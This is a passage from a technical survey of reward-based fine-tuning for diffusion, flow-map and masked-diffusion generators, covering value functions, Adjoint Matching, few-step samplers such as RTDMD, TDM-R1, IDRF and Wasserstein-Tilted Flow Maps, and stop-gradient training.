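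$$-(\nabla u_t)^\top(\sigma_t g_t - u_t)$$

to the right side. The first part of this term covers the effect of the changed control on the reward, and the second its effect on the penalty. For an optimal sampler, the average of $\sigma_t g_t$ at each state is $u_t$, so the term averages to zero there. Dropping it removes noise and saves the cost of differentiating the control.

The lean equation also follows from differentiating the soft value directly. The soft value's gradient is an average of $g_t$ over the base model's paths, with weights proportional to $e^{\lambda r(X_1)}$. The optimal sampler produces paths with these weights, so the lean gradients along its paths average to the soft value gradient. This generally isn't true of a partly trained sampler, but Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that the optimal control is still the only control at which training can settle.

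To update a flow model, the current sampler first generates a path under the memoryless schedule. The backward equation then carries the reward model's gradient from the finished sample to all the earlier states. The velocity network trains on the target $b_t + \tfrac12\sigma_t^2 g_t$ at each state, with the path and the gradients held fixed. In the running example with standard Gaussian data, $r(x)=x$ and $\lambda=1$, the gradient is 1 at $t=1$, 1.2 at $t=0.75$, 1 at $t=0.5$ and 0.4 at $t=0.25$, which matches the exact value gradient $t/S_t$. The velocity corrections $\tfrac12\sigma_t^2 g_t$ at the last three times are 0.4, 1 and 1.2. One path is enough here because the drift and the reward are both linear. For an image reward, $g_t$ varies from path to path and the regression averages it.

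The full version of this loss has the same gradient as the older continuous adjoint method, which differentiates the whole objective. Comparing Adjoint Matching with that method therefore comes close to isolating the effect of dropping the terms. On a text-to-image model trained with ImageReward at the same $\lambda$ and for about the same time, Adjoint Matching reached an HPSv2 score of 24.5 and the continuous adjoint method 21.3. (These scores are on a scale 100 times larger than VARD's.) Adjoint Matching had lower diversity (37.2 compared with 48.4), as one would expect from a sampler that had moved further towards the reward.

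### Which methods are value-based

One way to decide whether a method trains its sampler from a value function is to remove the value estimate and see whether a working algorithm remains. Removing the inner critic from DIA leaves a standard policy gradient, but VARD could not train its sampler without the value estimate.

| Method | Signal at an intermediate state | Underlying value | Value-based? |
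|---|---|---|---|
| DDPO, Flow-GRPO | Final reward minus a baseline | None at that state | No |
| DIA | Change in a critic's prediction, plus the usual advantage | Expected return of the current policy | Partly |
| VARD | Gradient of a critic | Expected reward of the current sampler | Yes |
| Value Matching | Guidance from a value network | Optimal value | Yes |
| Value-as-Return | Predicted return of a short segment | Optimal value | Yes |
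| Continuous-time q-learning | Error between successive predictions | Optimal value, with a penalty towards the data | Yes |
| Adjoint Matching | Reward gradient sent back along the path | Soft value, once training has converged | Yes, without a critic |

Whether Adjoint Matching counts as a value-based method is debatable. It doesn't estimate the value of a state, so a developer can't use it to rank two half-finished images. But its training target is an estimate of the value gradient, and at the optimum the sampler's control encodes that gradient.

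### One loss for many methods

Lee and colleagues argue that most of these distinctions concern how a method estimates the value gradient. Write $s_\theta$, $s_p$ and $s_{\text{old}}$ for the scores of the current sampler, the base model and the sampler before the latest update. Their common loss, called Reward Score Matching, is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[C_1(t)\Big(\big\|s_\theta - \big(s_p + \gamma(t)\hat\Psi_t\big)\big\|^2 + C_2(t)\,\|s_\theta - s_{\text{old}}\|^2\Big)\Big].$$

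The vector $\hat\Psi_t$ estimates the value gradient. The coefficients $\gamma$ and $C_1$ set its strength over time, and $C_2$ discourages abrupt changes. Policy-gradient methods estimate $\hat\Psi_t$ from rewards and noise using Stein's identity. SQDF and VGG-Flow instead differentiate the reward at a predicted clean image.

Predicted images are least reliable in the early, noisy states, and successful methods that use them reduce the reward signal there. Policy-gradient estimates are instead noisiest in the late steps, and the improved versions reduce the reward signal in those steps. Lee and colleagues used this to redesign TempFlow-GRPO, a policy-gradient method that runs several continuations from the same state. They concentrated the continuations on early steps, where the image's content takes shape. This raised the GenEval score to 0.97 about five times faster than the baseline,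 though they took the baseline's curve from a figure in its original paper instead of running it again.

The shared loss is useful for finding such improvements, but it doesn't show that the methods have the same target sampler, because almost any update that pulls the score towards the base model plus some signal can take this form. For example, completing the square puts the loss of VARD, which isn't in the comparison, in this form too. The comparison does include VGG-Flow, whose velocity penalty leads to a different output distribution from the KL penalty.

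Lee and colleagues call the policy-gradient estimate from full runs an unbiased estimate of the value gradient, but Stein's identity gives only the gradient of the expected reward. The soft value also subtracts the penalties still to come. In the two-point example at $x=0$, with outcomes $+1$ and $-1$, the slope of the soft value is proportional to 0.76 at $\lambda=1$ and 1.00 at $\lambda=5$, while the slope of the scaled expected reward under the optimal sampler is proportional to 0.42 and 0.001. At $\lambda=5$ the optimal sampler reaches $+1$ from either side of zero, so the expected reward is almost flat, and the two sides differ in the penalty for getting there. Subtracting the later log-ratios $\log(q/p)$ from the return recovers the missing part of the gradient.

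Lee and colleagues say their exact result doesn't cover several methods. Soft Q-learning and reward-weighted likelihood training have slightly different gradients, and DiffusionNFT, which regresses the velocity on a reward-guided target, is close but not equivalent. Diffusion-DPO learns from a fixed set of preferences and doesn't fit at all. They also don't list Adjoint Matching, though its loss has the right form, with the lean gradient as the estimator. They describe differentiating the reward through a full run as impractical and potentially unstable. Adjoint Matching sends a gradient back through the full run, which takes considerable time, but it needs only the base model's derivatives.

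Their own alternative uses the reward gradient at the finished image as the signal for every earlier state, without propagating it back along the path. It raised rewards faster than the methods that rely on predicted images, with a competitive trade-off between reward and distance from the base model. However, skipping the backward equation also removes its rescaling of the gradient. For Gaussian data and a linear reward at $t=0.5$, the equation multiplies the gradient by 1.98 in a direction where the data have standard deviation 10, and by 0.02 where they have standard deviation 0.1. Without it, both factors are 1, so the signal is about 50 times too strong in directions where real data hardly vary, and the penalty has to counteract the excess.

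VGG-Flow and the gradient-informed GFlowNet method each train a small network to correct the reward gradient at a predicted image. An exact correction would turn this gradient into the true value gradient. Lee and colleagues also found that the learned corrections were negligible and that removing them did not hurt performance. VGG-Flow's strong results are therefore evidence for following the reward gradient at a predicted image, not for learning a value function.

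## Few-step samplers with random steps

A sampler with four random steps is a decision process, just like one with fifty. The backward induction that gave the soft Bellman equation and the optimal transition does not require small steps, so both formulas hold exactly for any number of steps $K$, including the one to eight steps of a distilled generator. *Bridging Model-Based Optimization and Generative Modeling via Conservative Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (2024) proves this by induction for a discrete chain.

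### Which distribution the reward tilts

The base model in these formulas is the few-step sampler. Suppose a developer distils a 50-step model into four steps and then fine-tunes the four-step model with a KL penalty on each step. The target is the four-step model's output distribution, not the 50-step model's, reweighted by $e^{\lambda r}$. If distillation removed some kind of picture, fine-tuning under this penalty will not bring it back, however high its reward.

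The two distributions can differ a lot. *What One Sample Cannot See* (2026) calculates how much spread an ordinary model loses when it takes a few large deterministic steps on Gaussian data. With the best step spacing, the standard deviation is multiplied by $\cos(90°/K)^K$, which is 0 for one step, 0.5 for two, 0.73 for four and 0.86 for eight. For standard Gaussian data with $r(x)=x$ and $\lambda=1$, the tilted distribution has mean 1. Tilting the shrunken outputs instead gives means of 0.25, 0.53 and 0.73 for two, four and eight steps. Distillation trains the generator to avoid this shrinkage, but any that remains becomes part of the target.

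A distilled generator turns each noise vector into a recognisable picture at its first step, so the value $V_0$ depends on the starting noise. Penalising the steps while keeping the Gaussian start therefore biases the outputs, as it does for a diffusion without the memoryless schedule. Making the first step ignore the starting noise would remove the bias, but it would waste one of very few steps.

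### Steps too wide for a Gaussian

Most random samplers draw each step from a Gaussian, and the optimal transition may not be one. Take a base step with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$, and let the next state have the value

$$e^{V(x)} = \cosh(ax) = \tfrac12\big(e^{ax}+e^{-ax}\big).$$

This value is high on both sides and low in the middle, as when either of two pictures would score well but a blend of them would not. Multiplying the Gaussian density by $e^{ax}$ and completing the square gives

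$$e^{-x^2/2s^2}\,e^{ax} = e^{a^2s^2/2}\,e^{-(x-as^2)^2/2s^2}.$$

The $e^{-ax}$ term gives the mirror image, so the optimal step is an equal mixture of two Gaussians, centred at $as^2$ and $-as^2$. Each still has standard deviation $s$. The mixture has two peaks only if $as>1$.

The table uses $a=2$ and compares the optimum with a sampler that can shift the mean of its Gaussian but not its width. The last two columns give the expected value minus the KL penalty for one step starting at the centre.

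| Noise $s$ | Steps needed for a total variance of 1 | Centres of the optimum | Optimal step | Best shifted Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | ±0.02 | 0.0200 | 0.0196 |
| 0.5 | 4 | ±0.5 | 0.50 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 1 | ±2 | 2.00 | 1.38 |

At $s=0.1$ the two components overlap almost completely, so a single Gaussian loses almost nothing. At $s=1$ the best shifted Gaussian is centered near one of the peaks, at about $1.8$ or $-1.8$, and has little mass near the other. If the step can also change the Gaussian's width, the best choice is a broad Gaussian centered between the peaks. It reaches 1.77, but 38% of its samples land between $-1$ and $1$, compared with 16% for the optimum.

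A hundred small steps can produce the same two peaks even though each step is nearly Gaussian. The first steps move the sample slightly to one side by chance, and the value gradient there, $a\tanh(ax)$, then pushes it further in the same direction. A single large step can't use this feedback because its distribution is set before the sample moves.

Restricting the step also makes values read from the weights unreliable. The log-ratio of two Gaussians with equal width is linear in $x$, whereas the true value is symmetric. With the fine-tuned Gaussian centered at 1.8, the log-ratio is 1.98 at $x=2$ and $-5.22$ at $x=-2$, but the true value is 1.31 at both points. Even the best sampler in its family can therefore encode a value function with large errors.

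Large steps cause a similar problem even without a reward. Xiao, Kreis and Vahdat (2021) explain in *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* that the exact denoising step is Gaussian when the step is tiny or the data are Gaussian. Otherwise, one noisy image may match several clean ones, and a large step has to move toward one of them. *Gaussian Mixture Solvers for Diffusion Models* (2023) reaches the same conclusion from a Taylor expansion, in which the terms that make the step non-Gaussian grow with its size.

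Xiao and colleagues give the network a random vector as a second input, so the same state can lead to different clean predictions. The sampler then adds noise to the prediction to reach the next state. Two such steps produced competitive samples on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs. But the density of each step is an integral over the random vector with no closed form, so neither policy gradients nor log-ratios are available. A Gaussian mixture has an explicit density. *Improved DDIM Sampling with Moment Matching Gaussian Mixtures* (2023) replaces each Gaussian step of a pre-trained model with a mixture, without retraining, and predicts the largest benefit when there are few steps. A two-component mixture can represent the cosh optimum exactly, though these solvers were built to speed up sampling, not to optimize rewards.

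Another option keeps the Gaussian step and selects among its outputs. Uehara and colleagues describe value-based importance sampling, in which the sampler draws several candidates from the base step and keeps one with probability proportional to $e^V$. With enough candidates, this approaches the optimal transition, whatever its shape, and it needs no value gradient. But wide steps need many more candidates. In the cosh example with $s=1$, the weights are so uneven that 100 candidates give an effective sample size of about four. With $s=0.1$, the effective sample size is nearly 100.

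### One step

With $K=1$ there is no intermediate state left to value. The only value besides the reward itself is the one at the start, and the soft Bellman equation reduces to

$$e^{V_0} = \int p(x)\,e^{\lambda r(x)}\,dx = Z.$$

For a one-step sampler, the value function is a single number per prompt if the step includes the draw of the noise. In reinforcement learning, such a problem, with one choice and one reward, is called a bandit. In the earlier example with two intermediate states, a one-step version would produce the same share of good outputs directly, and the value function would provide only the normaliser. This could serve as a baseline for rewards, but it could not be used to distinguish promising half-finished samples from poor ones.

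An optimal one-step sampler has log-ratio $\lambda r(x)-\log Z$, so its weights encode the reward but no look-ahead. As with text, we cannot tell from the log-ratio alone whether this is the intended reward.

One-step networks usually have no formula for their output density either. Lee, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Few-Step Generative Models by Amortizing Sample-based Variational Inference*, present a method called FAV that needs only samples from the generator and from the base distribution. It works with a batch of outputs and computes a direction in which to move each one,

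$$\phi(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[k(x',x)\big(\nabla\log p(x')+\lambda\nabla r(x')\big)+\nabla_{x'}k(x',x)\Big],$$

where $x'$ runs over the batch and the kernel $k$ is largest for nearby samples. The first part moves samples towards regions that are common under the base model and have high reward. The last term pushes neighbours apart, which stops them from all ending at the best output. The generator then learns to produce the moved sample from the same noise.

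For a standard Gaussian base with $r(x)=x$ and $\lambda=1$, the bracketed gradient is $1-x'$. If the kernel is wide enough to be nearly constant, every sample moves by one minus the batch mean, and the movement stops when the mean reaches the correct value, 1. A narrower kernel is needed to get the spread right too.

FAV learns no value over intermediate states. In its robotics experiments the reward is a learned critic, but that critic scores only finished movements. Sohal and colleagues make the same point about a family of robot-learning methods, which assign credit to the action and never to a single generative decision. On 56 robot tasks with pre-recorded data, FAV averaged 54, compared with 48 for FQL, a one-step policy with the same architecture. After further practice on 30 of the tasks, FAV averaged 69 and FQL 54. The comparison is fairly clean because the two methods differ only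 in how they train the policy from the critic.

Lee, Kang and colleagues fine-tuned a four-step image flow map for aesthetic ratings and compared FAV with DRaFT, which backpropagates the reward through the sampler. Both raised the aesthetic score from 4.80 to about 6.6, but diversity fell from 0.83 to 0.75 with FAV and to 0.55 with DRaFT. FAV's weak point is the gradient $\nabla\log p$, which it estimates by smoothing over a finite set of base samples. This estimate is inaccurate in high dimensions, so for images FAV does the calculation on features from a pre-trained encoder, which reduces the error but does not eliminate it.

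### Random steps and a deterministic finish

With two or more steps, intermediate states return, and so does the problem of deciding which step deserves the credit. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Few-step Generators via Reward-Tilted Distribution Matching*, use four steps. At each one, the network predicts a clean sample $\hat x$, which also implies an estimate $\hat\varepsilon$ of the noise in the current state. The sampler mixes these with fresh noise $\varepsilon$ to reach time $t'$:

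$$x' = t'\,\hat x + (1-t')\Big(\cos\tfrac{\pi\eta}{2}\,\hat\varepsilon + \sin\tfrac{\pi\eta}{2}\,\varepsilon\Big).$$

At $\eta=0$ this is a deterministic flow step, and at $\eta=1$ all the noise is new. The experiments use $\eta=0.9$, so fresh noise makes up 98% of the noise variance. At the last step, $t'=1$ and the noise term vanishes, so the sampler takes three Gaussian steps followed by a deterministic one.

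RTDMD takes the many-step teacher as its reference, so its target no longer depends on what distillation lost. With $p$ now the teacher's distribution and $q$ the generator's, it minimises $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p^*)$, which again equals $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_q[r]$ plus a constant. The gradient of $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ comes from comparing two networks on noised outputs, one that models the teacher's distribution and one that is continually trained to model the generator's. In practice, the loss penalises the distribution after every step, pulling the intermediate states towards the teacher's original distribution. The optimal sampler's intermediate states follow a tilted distribution, so the optimum of this loss need not be exactly $p^*$.

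For the reward term, RTDMD trains the three random steps with a policy gradient and the last step with the derivative of the reward. To separate the contributions of the random steps, it generates a group of images from one prompt and picks a subset of the steps. Each image gets its own noise at the chosen steps, and the whole group shares noise at the others. Differences in reward then come mainly from the chosen steps, so RTDMD can assign credit to individual steps without learning a value function.

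On Stable Diffusion 3 with four steps, RTDMD reached an HPSv2 preference score of 0.321, compared with 0.281 for the teacher with 100 evaluations. HPSv2 was one of the training rewards, but RTDMD also beat the teacher on ImageReward, which was not (1.30 against 1.08). In an ablation on Stable Diffusion 3.5, replacing the ordinary group comparison with the shared-noise version, which assigns credit to each step more accurately, raised HPSv2 from 0.327 to 0.346. Adding the derivative through the last step barely changed that score. Regularising the network that tracks the generator's distribution, to keep the penalty estimate accurate, had a larger effect, raising HPSv2 from 0.319 to 0.346.

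### Building randomness around a deterministic jump

Many few-step generators are flow maps with no random steps. Adding Gaussian noise after a jump degrades their output, because the noisy state no longer has the distribution that the map requires at that time. *Flow-Map GRPO* also proves that the exact random transition over a long interval need not have the form of a fixed function plus independent Gaussian noise. Its method therefore uses a different random step, which keeps the distribution at each time correct if the map is exact.

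The sampler jumps to the intended time $r$, continues to a later anchor time, and then returns to $r$ by sampling. If the anchor is the data end, the sampler predicts a finished sample $\hat x$ and noises it again, which gives a Gaussian with mean $r\hat x$ and standard deviation $1-r$. If the anchor is only slightly later than $r$, the procedure adds a small amount of noise and a correction to the drift.

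These options add very different amounts of noise. With five equal steps and the noise setting at 1, the state at $r=0.4$ gets noise of standard deviation 0.6 from the data-end anchor and about 0.08 from the nearby one. By the cosh calculation, the optimal step's distribution has two peaks when $a$ exceeds about 1.7 in the first case and about 13 in the second. A Gaussian policy fits the narrower step much better, but that step explores fewer alternatives.

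During training, the sampler takes four random steps and one deterministic step. The method gives all four random steps the same credit, based on the final reward. It uses no learned value, and its clipped objective has no KL term. For MeanFlow, a flow map for text-to-image generation, accuracy at rendering written words rose from 35% to 85%. In a separate training run, the GenEval score rose from 0.50 to 0.85, but a general image-quality score fell from 4.17 to 3.21, which suggests over-optimisation.

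Results depend heavily on how the noise is constructed. On ImageNet, training with the corrected noise improved the Fréchet inception distance from 25.4 to 16.7, while training with the same noise but no drift correction worsened it to 70.1. The gains in text-to-image rewards carried over to other numbers of sampling steps, although these experiments used only one random seed.

### A learned reward for each step

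*TDM-R1* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to score intermediate states. It starts from a four-step generator and keeps the steps deterministic, so the final reward of a run can be assigned unambiguously to each state along it. For every prompt, the method generates a group of images and separates the runs with above-average rewards from the rest. A second diffusion model learns to assign higher scores to the intermediate states of the better runs. This score is built from the log-ratio between that model and a slowly updated copy of itself, much as the value function appears in the log-ratios of an optimal sampler.

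The generator then follows the gradient of this learned score at each step, with a penalty that keeps the distribution of its states close to the many-step teacher's. The reward can be a count or a yes-or-no judgement, because only the learned score has to be differentiable.

This score is a value function only in a loose sense. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* distinguishes reward models for noisy images from an explicit value critic. TDM-R1's network learns from comparisons within a group, so it learns which states are better but not their expected reward, and its training does not require it to satisfy a Bellman equation. Still, the score estimates how good an intermediate state is, which makes TDM-R1 the only value-based method among the few-step methods discussed here.

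The deterministic endpoint's reward is exact for the sample that the generator itself would produce from a state. Luo and colleagues describe it as an unbiased estimate of the average reward over all the clean samples that the state could become, but the two-point example showed that it can differ from that average. The network therefore learns something closer to the value of the current deterministic sampler than to the soft value.

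On GenEval, the four-step generator improved from 0.61 to 0.92. The many-step base model scored 0.63 with 80 evaluations, though reinforcement learning had already raised that model to 0.97. Image-quality scores outside the training reward stayed level or improved slightly. In an ablation, random steps slowed training and lowered the final reward, as one would expect if noise drawn after a state makes that state's label noisier. Random steps can therefore hurt training when a learned score supplies the gradient, even though a policy gradient requires them.

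### Revealing several tokens at once

Masked diffusion models generate text, DNA or image tokens by starting with every position hidden and revealing some at each step. The network outputs probabilities for the token at each hidden position, so the steps are already random and their probabilities are easy to compute. But each step draws its tokens independently, which limits the distributions it can represent, much as Gaussian steps limit a continuous sampler.

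Suppose one step reveals two letters, each A or B with equal probability, and $e^{\lambda r}$ is 9 if they match and 1 if they differ. The optimal step produces AA and BB 45% of the time each. Independent draws can make matches more common only by favouring one letter, and the best they achieve after subtracting the penalty is 1.11, compared with $\log 5 = 1.61$ for the optimum. Revealing the letters one after the other can reach the optimum, because the second draw can depend on the first. A sampler that reveals 200 letters in eight steps has to draw many letters independently at once.

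Gromadskii, Li and colleagues (2026), in *IDRF*, fine-tune samplers of this kind. The reward term is a policy gradient in which each run's credit is its reward minus the average reward of the other runs, and every token it revealed gets the same credit. IDRF learns no value function. It does train a second network, but to measure the penalty. This network learns to fill in masked tokens in the generator's own samples, and the penalty is the amount by which it outperforms the frozen base model at that task:

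$$L(f_{\text{base}}, q) - \min_f L(f, q) \;\ge\; \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p),$$

where $L(f,q)$ is the prediction loss of network $f$ on samples from the generator's distribution $q$. If the generator's samples look just like the base model's, a specialised network has nothing to gain. The bound holds for any sampler, so the generator can take a few steps while $p$ remains the distribution of the base model run in continuous time.

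In an experiment on regulatory DNA, the task was to raise predicted activity in liver cells. With eight steps, IDRF reached an activity of 7.22, and a separate model predicted that 95% of the sequences would be accessible to the cell's machinery. Without the penalty, activity rose to 7.68, but only 38% of the sequences were predicted to be accessible. DRAKES, an earlier method with 128 steps, had lower activity (5.61) and similar accessibility (92%). The DRAKES sequences were more like highly active natural ones, with a correlation of 0.89 in three-letter frequencies, compared with 0.68 for IDRF. For product reviews generated in 32 steps, every IDRF sample ended properly, while 91% of samples from the model trained on reward alone ran to the length limit.

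The theorem assumes an optimal second network and a loss computed on finished samples, but the practical loss uses the generator's predictions from partly revealed sequences. With an optimal second network, the practical loss bounds the divergence for a mixture of one-step completions of those sequences. Gromadskii and colleagues leave open how to control the distribution of the finished samples themselves.

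## Few-step samplers with deterministic jumps

For a deterministic flow with a penalty on added velocity, the best correction at an intermediate state is to add the value gradient to the velocity there. A few-step flow map never evaluates that instantaneous velocity when it samples. It makes long jumps, $X_{s,t}(x) = x + (t-s)\,v_{s,t}(x)$, using the average velocity $v_{s,t}$. The same network takes both times as inputs and gives the instantaneous velocity as $v_{t,t}$, but its architecture doesn't force its outputs for different pairs of times to be consistent, so training can change the output for one pair without making the matching change to the others.

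For standard Gaussian data with $r(x)=x$ and $\lambda=1$, the base map from noise to data is the identity, so $v_{0,1}(x)=0$. The optimal control adds $1/\sqrt{S_t}$ to the velocity, where $S_t=(1-t)^2+t^2$, and a sampler that follows the corrected velocity in small steps reaches an output mean of $\pi/2\approx1.57$. Training that changes only $v_{t,t}$ leaves the output mean of a one-step sampler at 0. Training that only adds 1.57 to $v_{0,1}$ gives the one-step sampler the right mean, but a sampler that takes 50 short jumps still has a mean of 0.

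### When the velocity and the jumps disagree

Mammadov and colleagues report that, in early experiments, training a flow map directly on the control objective led to reward hacking, in which the jump gained reward without a matching change in the velocity. They give no measurements of this. The reward depends on the full jump $X_{0,1}$, but the penalty depends only on how far $v_{t,t}$ has moved from the base velocity. In the Gaussian example, adding $c$ to $v_{0,1}$ raises the reward by $c$ and leaves the penalty at zero, however large $c$ is. Only a separate self-distillation loss, which trains the jumps to agree with the velocity, counteracts this.

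*FlowMap-OPD* (Li, Wan and Zhu, 2026) provides measurements of the opposite failure, in which the velocity improves but the jumps lag. It trains a few-step student to imitate teachers already fine-tuned with reinforcement learning. The student uses its own jumps to reach intermediate states, and at each state the loss compares its instantaneous velocity with the teacher's. A separately weighted consistency term penalises disagreement between the student's jumps and its velocity. In one experiment on 100 ImageNet classes, the teacher had been fine-tuned with a reward for matching the distribution of real images. The table gives the Fréchet inception distance of the student's samples, where lower is better.

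| Student | 4 evaluations | 5 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 22.5 | 22.7 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| Velocity loss only | 23.6 | 21.4 | 19.3 | 19.2 |
| With consistency term, weight 0.01 | 18.1 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.6 |
| With consistency term, weight 1 | 41.4 | 40.3 | 37.2 | 34.7 |
| Jumps matched directly to the teacher's | 36.9 | 32.3 | 28.4 | 27.5 |

With the velocity loss alone, the student improved clearly at 16 evaluations but got slightly worse at four, where the jumps are longest. Adding a small consistency term extended the improvement to the long jumps. A large one ruined the student, probably because the term penalizes only disagreement between the velocity and the jumps, which the network can reduce by moving its velocity back towards its old jumps. In a text-to-image version of the test, raising the term's weight from 0 to 1 cut the disagreement from 0.80 to 0.18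 but raised the velocity error from 0.017 to 0.171.

Matching the jumps directly gave worse results than matching velocities, with each approach at its best setting, even though the sampler itself uses jumps. Li and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the teacher's and student's pre-trained models, which the student has to copy along with the effect of the reward. When teacher and student shared a pre-trained model, direct matching did much better, but still did worse than matching velocities (0.834 against 0.883 on rendering written words).

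They also bound the error of a jump of length $h$. Suppose that along the teacher's path the student's velocity is wrong by at most $\varepsilon_v$, and its jumps violate their own velocity by at most $\varepsilon_c$. The jump then misses the teacher's endpoint by at most

$$h\,\varepsilon_c + \big(h + \tfrac12 M h^2\big)\,\varepsilon_v ,$$

where $M$ limits how fast the student's average velocity changes with position. Their simplest example has a true velocity of zero and a student whose jumps are $X_{s,t}(x) = x + (t-s)^2 a$. Its instantaneous velocity is exactly right, yet a single jump from noise to data misses by $a$. With $N$ equal jumps the error falls to $a/N$, so a test with many steps would hardly notice the fault.

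Ignoring the distinction altogether also hurts training. Lin, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *FewStepRL*, applied training methods designed for instantaneous velocities to a four-step image generator, with and without converting its average velocity to an instantaneous one. For DiffusionNFT, which regresses the velocity on a reward-guided target, substituting the average velocity lowered the combined training reward from 1.450 to 1.440. Recovering the instantaneous velocity before applying the method raised it to 1.509. Each figure comes from a single run.

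### Fine-tuning a flow map with a value gradient

Wasserstein-Tilted Flow Maps (WTF), a method by Mammadov and colleagues, trains the velocity using a value gradient and the jumps using the velocity. It performs policy iteration for the deterministic control problem in small updates, using a frozen copy of the network as the current policy. We write $\bar v$ and $\bar X$ for the frozen copy's velocities and jumps, $\tilde v$ and $\tilde X$ for those of the network being trained, and $b$ for the base velocity.

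An update starts by drawing a noise vector $x_0$ and two times $t<\tau$. Three jumps of the frozen copy then produce a path:

$$x_t = \bar X_{0,t}(x_0), \qquad x_\tau = \bar X_{t,\tau}(x_t), \qquad x_1 = \bar X_{\tau,1}(x_\tau).$$

The state $x_t$ is on-policy, meaning the current sampler would reach it by itself. Finding such a state and its finished sample with an ordinary flow takes tens of simulation steps.

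The value of $x_t$ under the current policy is the scaled final reward minus the control cost still to be paid, which is an integral over all later times. WTF estimates the integral from the single time $\tau$:

$$\hat V = \lambda\, r(x_1) - \frac{1-t}{2}\,\big\|\bar v_{\tau,\tau}(x_\tau) - b_\tau(x_\tau)\big\|^2 .$$

Because $\tau$ is uniform between $t$ and 1, the cost at $\tau$ times the length of the interval equals the integral on average. In the Gaussian example with the optimal control, the remaining cost at $t=0$ is $\pi/4\approx0.79$, and single estimates lie between 0.5 and 1. The reward term adds no sampling noise, since a deterministic path has only one endpoint. The estimate also avoids the bias that the logarithm adds to estimates of the soft value. However, $\hat V$ is unbiased only if the frozen copy's jumps compose exactly and agree with its velocity. Otherwise, $x_1$ differs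 from the endpoint reached by following the velocity.

WTF then differentiates $\hat V$ with respect to $x_t$, backwards through the last two jumps. The resulting gradient $\hat g$ is the training target for the added velocity at that state, in the loss

$$\big\|\tilde v_{t,t}(x_t) - b_t(x_t) - \hat g\,\big\|^2 .$$

In the Gaussian example, the control cost does not depend on position, so one draw gives the exact value gradient $1/\sqrt{S_t}$ without a critic. A critic would predict future reward from the current state. Here the flow map predicts the final sample, and the reward function scores it.

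The last ingredient is self-distillation, which brings the jumps into line with the new velocity. If a sampler starts a moment later, from a point slightly further along the path, it should still land in the same place. WTF penalises violations of this rule:

$$\Big\|\partial_s \tilde X_{s,t}(x_s) + \mathrm{sg}\big[\nabla\tilde X_{s,t}(x_s)\;\tilde v_{s,s}(x_s)\big]\Big\|^2 .$$

The symbol sg marks a stop-gradient, which leaves the value of the bracketed term unchanged but treats it as a constant when computing gradients. The velocity is inside the brackets, so this loss moves the jumps towards the velocity and affects the velocity only through shared weights. After each update, the frozen copy takes either the network's new weights or a running average of its recent weights.

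### The fixed-point theorem

Mammadov and colleagues prove that any fixed point of this procedure is optimal. A fixed point is a network that equals its frozen copy and is a stationary point of both losses when the targets are held fixed. At such a point, the velocity is $\tilde v_{t,t} = b_t + \nabla V^*_t$, where $V^*$ is the optimal value function of the control problem. The jumps are the exact flow map of this velocity.

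The proof begins with the self-distillation loss, which is a convex quadratic in the jumps when its targets are frozen and has a minimum of zero. A network that training on this loss leaves unchanged therefore has jumps that match its own velocity exactly. This makes the value estimate unbiased, so the regression sets the added velocity equal to the gradient of the network's own value function. As in policy iteration, such a control is optimal.

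This argument requires a base velocity that varies regularly with position, and a reward that is bounded above and has a bounded, continuous gradient. The linear reward in the example isn't bounded above, but its optimum is still finite. The starting noise must be able to reach every state, and training must cover every pair of times. The theorem also replaces the network with a class of smooth functions rich enough to fit any target, and uses exact averages instead of random batches.

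The theorem does not show that training reaches a fixed point, or that a network near one is nearly optimal. In some cases, no smooth fixed point exists. In the earlier example of a reward bump five standard deviations from the data's mean, no smooth velocity field is optimal once $\lambda$ exceeds about 7.2, so by the theorem none can be a fixed point.

At a fixed point, a developer can compute the value gradient from the weights as $\tilde v_{t,t}-b_t$, even if the deployed sampler makes a single jump and visits no intermediate states. The value function then describes the path that the jump compresses into one step. If the jumps and the velocity are inconsistent, the subtraction gives the value gradient for a path that the deployed sampler doesn't follow.

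### Targets built from the network's own predictions

Self-distillation closely resembles temporal-difference learning, the standard way to bootstrap a critic. Temporal-difference learning trains the critic using known rewards and its own frozen prediction at the next state. Similarly, self-distillation trains a flow map's jump from $s$ to $t$ using a known velocity and the map's own frozen jump from slightly later. WTF's value estimate does not bootstrap, because it always uses the actual reward of a finished sample.

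Shen, Goldstein and colleagues (2026), in *How I learned to stop worrying and love StopGrads*, put both kinds of training into one template:

$$L[f] = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\,\big\|f(x) - \mathrm{sg}\big[T[f,y](x)\big]\big\|^2 .$$

Here $f$ is the learned function and $y$ a random training label. The rule $T$ builds the target from $f$ and must depend on $y$ linearly, up to a constant. For a critic, $T$ is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. For MeanFlow, a common way to train flow maps, the label is the straight-line velocity $x_1-x_0$, and

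$$T = y + (t-s)\big(\partial_s v_{s,t} + \nabla v_{s,t}\,y\big).$$

They prove that training is stationary exactly when $f = T[f,\mathbb{E}[y\mid x]]$ everywhere the training data reach. For the critic this is the Bellman equation, and for MeanFlow it is an equation that only the true flow map solves. One full step of such an update replaces $f$ with its target, as in value iteration.

MeanFlow needs the stop-gradient to learn the correct flow map, not just to save memory. The coefficient of the random label in $T$ is $I+(t-s)\nabla v_{s,t}$, which is the derivative of the jump with respect to its starting point. Without the stop-gradient, the network could lower its loss by shrinking this derivative to reduce the effect of the label's noise. Its jumps would then depend too little on where they start, and the true flow map would no longer be a stationary point. Similarly, in temporal-difference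 learning without a stop-gradient, a critic can lower its loss by making its predictions more similar across the possible next states.

Training may not converge to a stationary point even when there is only one. The one-weight critic from earlier had a single stationary point, at the correct weight of zero, but diverged when more than 80% of its updates used the early state. Stop-gradient updates can also cycle without converging, because they need not be the gradient of any loss.

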